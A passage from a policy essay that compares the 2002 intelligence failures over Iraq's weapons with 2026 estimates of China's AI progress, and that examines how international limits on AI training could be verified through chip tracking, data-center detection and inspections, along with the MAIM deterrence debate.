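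Public plans cannot settle the matter either, because a government with a secret project would also publish plans about hospitals. China's smaller share of computing power might mean that Beijing has not made superintelligence a priority, or only that American export controls have kept it from buying more chips.

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee described a different aim, arguing that China spreads cheap open-weight models to make other countries depend on them. They cited a government directive to build an open-source system with "international influence" and wrote that Chinese companies had used fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models. If so, this is evidence of a determined effort to catch up and win customers, but not of a plan to reach superintelligence first. A company that relies on copying may also find it hard to overtake the company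 it copies.

The committees contrasted this with America's own race to build "Super Intelligence", but an executive order had directed federal agencies to use that term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November 2026.

In 2002, the agencies' claims about Iraq's weapons, programs, capability and intent each needed separate evidence, and so do claims about China's AI. Outsiders can test released models fairly well and roughly estimate computing power, but they know little about secret projects or what China's leaders would do with a much stronger model. An analyst who infers a secret crash program from China's general ambition to lead in AI is repeating the agencies' reasoning about Saddam.

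### How the two cases compare

| | Iraq in 2002 | China's AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an active program? | No, except for missiles | Yes, and companies sell the results |
| What those being watched say | We have no weapons | Our models are as good as America's |
| New evidence | Almost none from inside the country from 1998 until late 2002 | New models to test every few weeks |
| Earlier surprise | The nuclear program discovered in 1991 | DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 |
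| Usual response | Sanctions, air strikes and finally invasion | Export controls and faster development |

The earlier surprises are the closest parallel. DeepSeek was little known when its R1 model "wiped $1 trillion off U.S. tech stocks" (Gul 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). Investors had underestimated how good a cheap Chinese model could be, but the fall in share prices measured their surprise rather than the model's ability. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models were an average of seven months behind and never less than four.

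After 1991, analysts were so afraid of underestimating Iraq again that they overestimated it. The reaction to Kimi may have been a milder case of this. People who remembered DeepSeek had reason to take a new Chinese model seriously, and some then read too much into a few leaderboards. But regular testing makes it harder to keep believing something on old evidence. Government testers published evidence against the claim about Kimi within a week, whereas the mistake about Iraq lasted for years.

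Other problems with the Iraq intelligence also affect estimates of China's AI progress. Several leaderboards can seem to confirm one another when they all reward the same coding skills, much as reports from one informant looked like reports from several. Counts of Chinese chips, like the UN's material balance, depend on unreliable records. Axios reported that Chinese companies had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through extensive smuggling networks, which do not keep reliable records. A chip missing from the count may be in a Chinese data center or in another country, or the count may be wrong.

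Beliefs about secret models are at the greatest risk of becoming impossible for evidence to weaken. Someone who thinks China is hiding a superior model can explain every mediocre public release as part of the deception. China's computing power sets a rough limit on how good a hidden model could be. Even if the estimate of China's share missed half of its chips, and the true figure was 20 percent of the world total rather than 10, China would have less than a third as much computing power as the United States. Better methods could make up some of the difference. A frontier model also needs large and expensive equipment, as uranium enrichment does, so it is harder to hide than a few liters of anthrax.

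Outsiders could also lose their best evidence. The House committees wrote that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, analysts would have to rely on older tests, company claims and informants, as US agencies did after inspectors left Iraq in 1998. They might then mistake a commercial decision to withhold weights for a sign that China had something to hide.

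The two cases differ most in what governments do with their beliefs. Nobody is seriously proposing to invade a nuclear-armed country because of a benchmark score. Semafor reported that in August 2026 the White House was drafting a plan to make other countries choose between the American and Chinese sides in AI. Measures like this do much less damage than a war, and a government can reverse them when new evidence arrives. Acting on a wrong belief may still do harm. A government that wrongly thinks it is about to lose a race might skip safety tests, and one that wrongly feels secure might leave banks and hospitals unprepared for models like GLM-5.3.

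A mistaken belief about AI can also become true because governments act on it, which could not have happened with the belief about Iraq. Suppose the United States and China would each speed up if it thought the other was more than 50 percent likely to be racing. American leaders put the chance at 60 percent and speed up, although China is not racing. Chinese leaders notice, raise their own estimate from 30 to 70 percent, and speed up too. American analysts then find real evidence of a Chinese race and conclude that they were right all along. Searchers in Iraq eventually discovered that the weapons were not there, but in a race like this one, nobody may ever find out that the original belief was false.

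### How a shock can empower people with a plan

Iraq also suggests a lesson for AI policy that does not depend on intelligence errors. A shock can give power to people who already have a plan, even if the plan does not address the cause of the shock.

From 1997 the Project for the New American Century, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States should use its power more boldly, including by removing Saddam. This was one of several views among Republicans. As a candidate, Bush called for a "humble" foreign policy and opposed nation-building. After he took office, Powell's State Department was cautious about acting without allies, and Rice was mostly concerned with Russia and China. Without the September 11 attacks, the people who wanted a war to overthrow Saddam would probably not have got one.

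Iraq had nothing to do with the attacks, but the attacks made this group's general outlook seem right, because the group had warned about hostile states and terrible weapons. Most Americans had not been calling for an invasion before officials argued for one. The officials also feared much worse attacks to come.

Something similar could follow a serious AI accident or attack. If criminals used a model to kill thousands of people, governments might do much more than try to prevent that kind of crime. People who worry mainly about AI escaping human control might suddenly get restrictions they had long wanted, and so might people who want to cut China off from American technology. Either group could choose or carry out its policy badly, as the Bush administration did in Iraq. This suggests that anyone who wants a good response should work out the details beforehand, because there will be little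 time afterward.

The argument relies heavily on one case, and other shocks had different effects. Covid killed far more people than the September 11 attacks but did not lead to a comparable campaign against worse pandemics, perhaps because people react differently to disease than to an enemy. A detailed plan is not enough either. Before the invasion, the State Department ran a large study, the Future of Iraq Project, on how to govern the country after Saddam, but the Pentagon took charge of the occupation and largely ignored the study.

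## Whether a country could prove that it had limited its AI development

Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed, because it had destroyed its weapons in secret and kept few records. A country that promised to limit its AI development would likewise have to show that its declared work stayed within the limit and that it was doing no other work in secret. Engineers have promising ways to check declared work, but finding secret work is harder, especially if even a small project could matter.

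Most proposals for such a limit restrict computing power, because chips and data centers are easier to see than ideas. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals. Four of them include a ceiling on the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model, and the ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27. The number of calculations in a training run is:

*chips × useful calculations per chip per second × seconds*

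Researchers usually count chips in units of Nvidia's H100. If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, 10,000 of them running for 100 days do about 3.5 × 10^25 calculations. That is about 35 times the lowest ceiling but less than 4 percent of the highest.

### Counting chips and finding data centers

Inspectors would probably start with a material balance, as UNSCOM did in Iraq, but their figures could come from the chips' manufacturers rather than from the country under inspection. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think an agreement could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center because there are so few suppliers.

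Chips already sold are more of a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. With more work, they could probably trace all but about a million, or 5 percent of the total, but that would still be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips each. As with Iraq's missing mustard shells, the gap would not show that anyone was hiding chips.

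Tracing a chip to its owner also does not show where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that held about 15 percent of the chips, though it had looked only for the largest ones. Inspectors could search for the others from above or through electricity records, and both methods work best on large sites:

| Size in H100s | Power use | How easy it is to find if nobody is hiding it |
|---|---|---|
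| 100,000 | About 130 megawatts | Hard to miss |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Usually visible to satellites, because the cooling equipment is unusual for the size of building |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive on the outside |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the figure of 130 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use. The claim about satellites relies on a single public study, in which a computer program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could fully rule out a data center with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state were deliberately hiding it, although one at the top of that range would be difficult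 to conceal.

Searching for small sites would also produce many false alarms. The world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centers that use more than 0.1 megawatts. If a test wrongly flagged 1 percent of 20,000 such sites, inspectors would have 200 false alarms to explain, and a government that already suspected its rival could treat any of them as evidence of cheating.

### Checking what known computers did

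Inspectors would also need to know what the declared data centers were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to find out. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary spying.

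In one technical method, the developer keeps its training code, its data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Inspectors choose a few intervals at random, rerun them on a small cluster that both sides trust, and check that each rerun produces the next saved copy. A match shows that the training happened as declared. To find out whether the data center did anything else, inspectors estimate its total computing from the power meters and subtract the declared work.

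This is another material balance, and small errors matter here too. A data center with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year. If the inspectors' estimate is off by 3 percent, they could miss 1.1 million chip-days, slightly more than 10,000 chips would use in 100 days.

Security features inside AI chips could eventually make verification less prone to error. A chip would keep a protected log of what it ran, and inspectors could check the log without seeing the model. But a state might not trust chips that its rival had designed, and owners might have to replace older chips that were easy to tamper with.

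Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified. They concluded that states could eventually be confident that others were following rules on large-scale AI, meaning the use of thousands of chips for months. But they expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers have made much more progress. Engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of the devices these methods require.

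Whistleblower programs could start much sooner. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, which might have persuaded Iraqi scientists who were afraid to talk. But Curveball was seeking asylum when he invented his mobile laboratories, and rewards for reporting secret AI projects would attract other fabricators.

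Inspectors would therefore need the right to visit the places informants named. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member state at short notice, and the other state may not refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever demanded such an inspection.

### Progress without a large training run

A country could keep every promise about large training runs and still make its AI more capable, most clearly by improving its algorithms. Scher cites a study of the new techniques behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those techniques with computing power equal to fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

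Research can still be monitored. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Scher estimates that the people who matter for advanced AI research number in the tens of thousands, few enough for intelligence agencies to watch for signs of a secret project. He guesses that a credible ban would cut research on advanced AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a secret project will need computers but hardly any people who might reveal it.

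Better algorithms also weaken any fixed ceiling. If their efficiency doubled every year, after three years a run of 10^25 calculations would produce a model that had once needed 8 × 10^25. The agreement would have to cut its ceiling to an eighth to keep the same limit on ability. Violators could then use smaller facilities, which inspectors are less likely to find. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden computers to be the first part of an agreement to fail.

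According to *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, many tasks that a model cannot do with little reasoning become possible when users let it run longer with enough computing power. Limiting a model's training therefore does not set a fixed limit on what it can do, and inspectors who test it only briefly may underestimate it.

Developers can also divide the work among several companies or countries. Inspectors might then know about every site and still not realize that the sites were working on the same model. They would need a rule for adding up the work done at different sites and cooperation from every country involved.

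### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

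*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this dispute to explain why better technology may not be enough to verify limits on AI. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, says that each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice between them could not be settled by science. Suppose that instruments detect 50 unexplained tremors in a year, that five are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would give them a 28 percent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would give them a 55 percent chance. A government that thinks a few small tests would hardly matter may be satisfied with 28 percent, while one that fears any test may find 55 percent far too low.

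Daley argues that AI could trap governments in a loop:

1. To check a limit, inspectors need information about a country's chips, data centers and training runs. The same information can reveal military projects, industrial secrets and how quickly the country could expand its computing power.
2. The country therefore restricts what inspectors can see.
3. The restrictions leave doubt about whether it is complying.
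4. Opponents of the agreement in the other country point to this doubt and demand stricter checks.
5. Stricter checks would expose more secrets, so the inspected country becomes more reluctant to allow them.

The first two steps are Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between reassurance and security. Daley adds domestic politics and the effect of AI on inspection. AI can help inspectors find violations in a mass of records, but it can also help them work out secrets from records that look harmless. A country also has to consider what its rival might learn from stored data a few years later, using better AI. Better monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

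UNSCOM's dispute with Saddam over access to his palaces followed much the same course. But states have sometimes avoided the loop. Scher notes that from the 1970s onward, American and Russian nuclear arms treaties let each side monitor the other with its own satellites and other instruments, and forbade interference with them. Such monitoring should also work for the largest data centers, though it would not show what the chips inside were doing.

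Daley suggests slowing the loop by limiting inspectors to the information they need and letting the inspected country check what they keep. Scientists from both sides would test the methods together before their governments took firm positions. Such testing helped with the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, but took two decades. Daley also admits that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expected a small lead to bring it lasting dominance would have little reason to let a rival inspect its work.

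### The case that AI limits cannot be verified

Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic. In a chapter of a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look almost the same and it is becoming part of nearly everything an army or a company does. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but Vaynman and Volpe think an inspector examining an advanced AI model would probably need to see algorithms and training data that matter to both the country's army and its economy.

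They conclude that efforts to control AI itself will fail. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" and agree to mark military AI systems, for example with distinct hardware, so that others can recognize them.

Vaynman and Volpe disagree with Baker and colleagues mainly about whether inspectors could check a claim without learning the secrets behind it. If chips could keep trustworthy logs that revealed nothing else, Vaynman and Volpe's objection would be much weaker, but nobody has shown that such logs work against a state determined to cheat.

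Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any agreement to limit AI development. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. They also expect that China would cheat while American courts forced American companies to comply, and they cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms treaties. They would rather the United States deny China chips and the machines for making them.

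Dodge and Hochberg are right that counting computers cannot show how people use a model, but this is a weaker argument against limits on very large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. The export controls they favor also depend on knowing where chips go, and they describe how badly governments enforce those controls now. If the United States could track chips well enough to keep them from China, it would have much of what it needed to verify an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that export controls are useful even when some chips get through, whereas an agreement might fail if one large cluster stayed hidden.

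The prediction that China would cheat is a reason to demand strong evidence that it has limited its AI development. Treating the prediction as evidence of cheating would repeat the mistake analysts made with Iraq, when they used the country's reputation in place of information about its weapons.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States that could not agree on inspections might rely on threats instead. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argued that no major power would let a rival use superintelligence to dominate it. If a state made an aggressive bid for such dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, and expecting this should discourage states from trying.

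MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could retaliate. But under MAIM a state would act before its rival succeeded. It might begin with a cyberattack and move to missile strikes on data centers if milder measures failed. Hendrycks and a colleague have compared such attacks to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They are also close to the attack on suspicion that Debs and Monteiro analyzed.

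A state following this policy has to know when a rival is making a bid for dominance. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from an institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, points out that the plan requires some level of progress that rivals can detect and stop in time. The critic Jason Ross Arnold doubted that they could. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he gave four reasons:

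- Chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter more. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials for this reason.
- A breakthrough might come too quickly for rivals to notice and respond.
- Many laboratories at many sites may share the work, which is a lot for spies to watch.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis, and a spy who is monitoring a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

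Arnold warned of two kinds of error. In a false positive, the United States might see China stockpiling chips, decide that it was close to superintelligence and respond with sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. In a false negative, American spies might overlook a powerful new kind of model until it was too late.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how accurate spies would have to be. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance, and that spies raise the alarm 80 percent of the time when it is and 20 percent of the time when it is not. After an alarm, the chance of a real bid is only 31 percent. If a state responded to every alarm with sabotage, about seven in ten acts of sabotage would hit a rival that was not making a bid. The spies would also miss one real bid in five. For a state to be 90 percent sure after an alarm,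 the false alarm rate would have to fall from 20 percent to about 1 percent.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM. Governments would still spy on each other and consider sabotage, so it would be safer for them to discuss what they would not tolerate and to start with limited measures. They suggested one clear warning sign, a large number of AI systems designing their successors without human help. They wrote that most forecasts put superintelligence months to years after that point, which would leave time to respond. They also wanted verification, but expected states to accept it only after deterrence had given them a reason to.

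Avoiding the name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) would not make governments better informed, but a public policy of sabotage could make leaders more willing to act on weak evidence. Starting with limited action also has risks. After the limited bombing of Iraq in 1998, inspectors stayed out of the country for almost four years.

In one argument, Hendrycks and Khoja repeat a mistake that analysts made about Iraq. They write that if a rival protected its AI projects against attack and refused to be open about them, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a country might do the same because its rivals had threatened to sabotage them. If either motive is about equally likely to lead to this behavior, observers can infer very little from it about which motive the country has.

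States may also be less willing to attack than MAIM assumes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine them going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Karl Mueller, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders' beliefs will matter more than the facts. Leaders who wrongly thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might still attack, so he advises the leading country not to exaggerate what its AI will be able to do.

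### What an agreement could learn from Iraq

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that looked to nuclear arms control for lessons about AI. It concluded that even the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, which critics often cite as a reason to reject the comparison, can be informative, because it is useful to learn why an old method would fail. The differences between AI and Iraq's weapons programs can be informative for the same reason.

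Countries should keep good records even before they have an agreement, because records that begin only when a country joins one cannot explain what happened to the chips it bought earlier. South Africa could open its records to inspectors after it gave up its nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq had to rebuild its accounts from memory and scrap metal. AI records would cover where chips go and what large clusters are used for. Scher also suggests a digitally signed ledger of a developer's code, which would make later changes easy to detect. The developer could keep the contents private until inspectors had a reason to ask for them.

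A country that gives something up should shut it down or destroy it in front of witnesses. This works well for chips, which inspectors can count, switch off and keep under watch, but badly for trained models, because anyone who has the file can copy it perfectly. Inspectors who watched a company delete a model would know only that one copy was gone. In this respect chips are like Iraq's missiles, and models are more like its anthrax, which Iraq could have regrown from a small hidden sample. An agreement should therefore rely mainly on controlling the hardware.

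The parties should also agree in advance on what evidence would be enough. Iraq never knew how many missing shells the Security Council would overlook, and American officials eventually said that even full compliance would not end sanctions. An AI agreement could specify the smallest secret training run that inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly they must be able to detect it, and with what probability. It could define serious violations and how the other side may respond to them. It could also give countries a period to correct false declarations without punishment, so that they would not face Iraq's choice between confessing to an old lie and defending it.

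If inspectors had good records and meters they trusted, a country could probably convince them that its known data centers had stayed within a limit, but it could not prove that none of its scientists were improving algorithms on a handful of chips. Governments would have to decide before signing an agreement whether they could accept that uncertainty, because even a country that kept its promises could never satisfy them if they treated every small gap as a sign of cheating.
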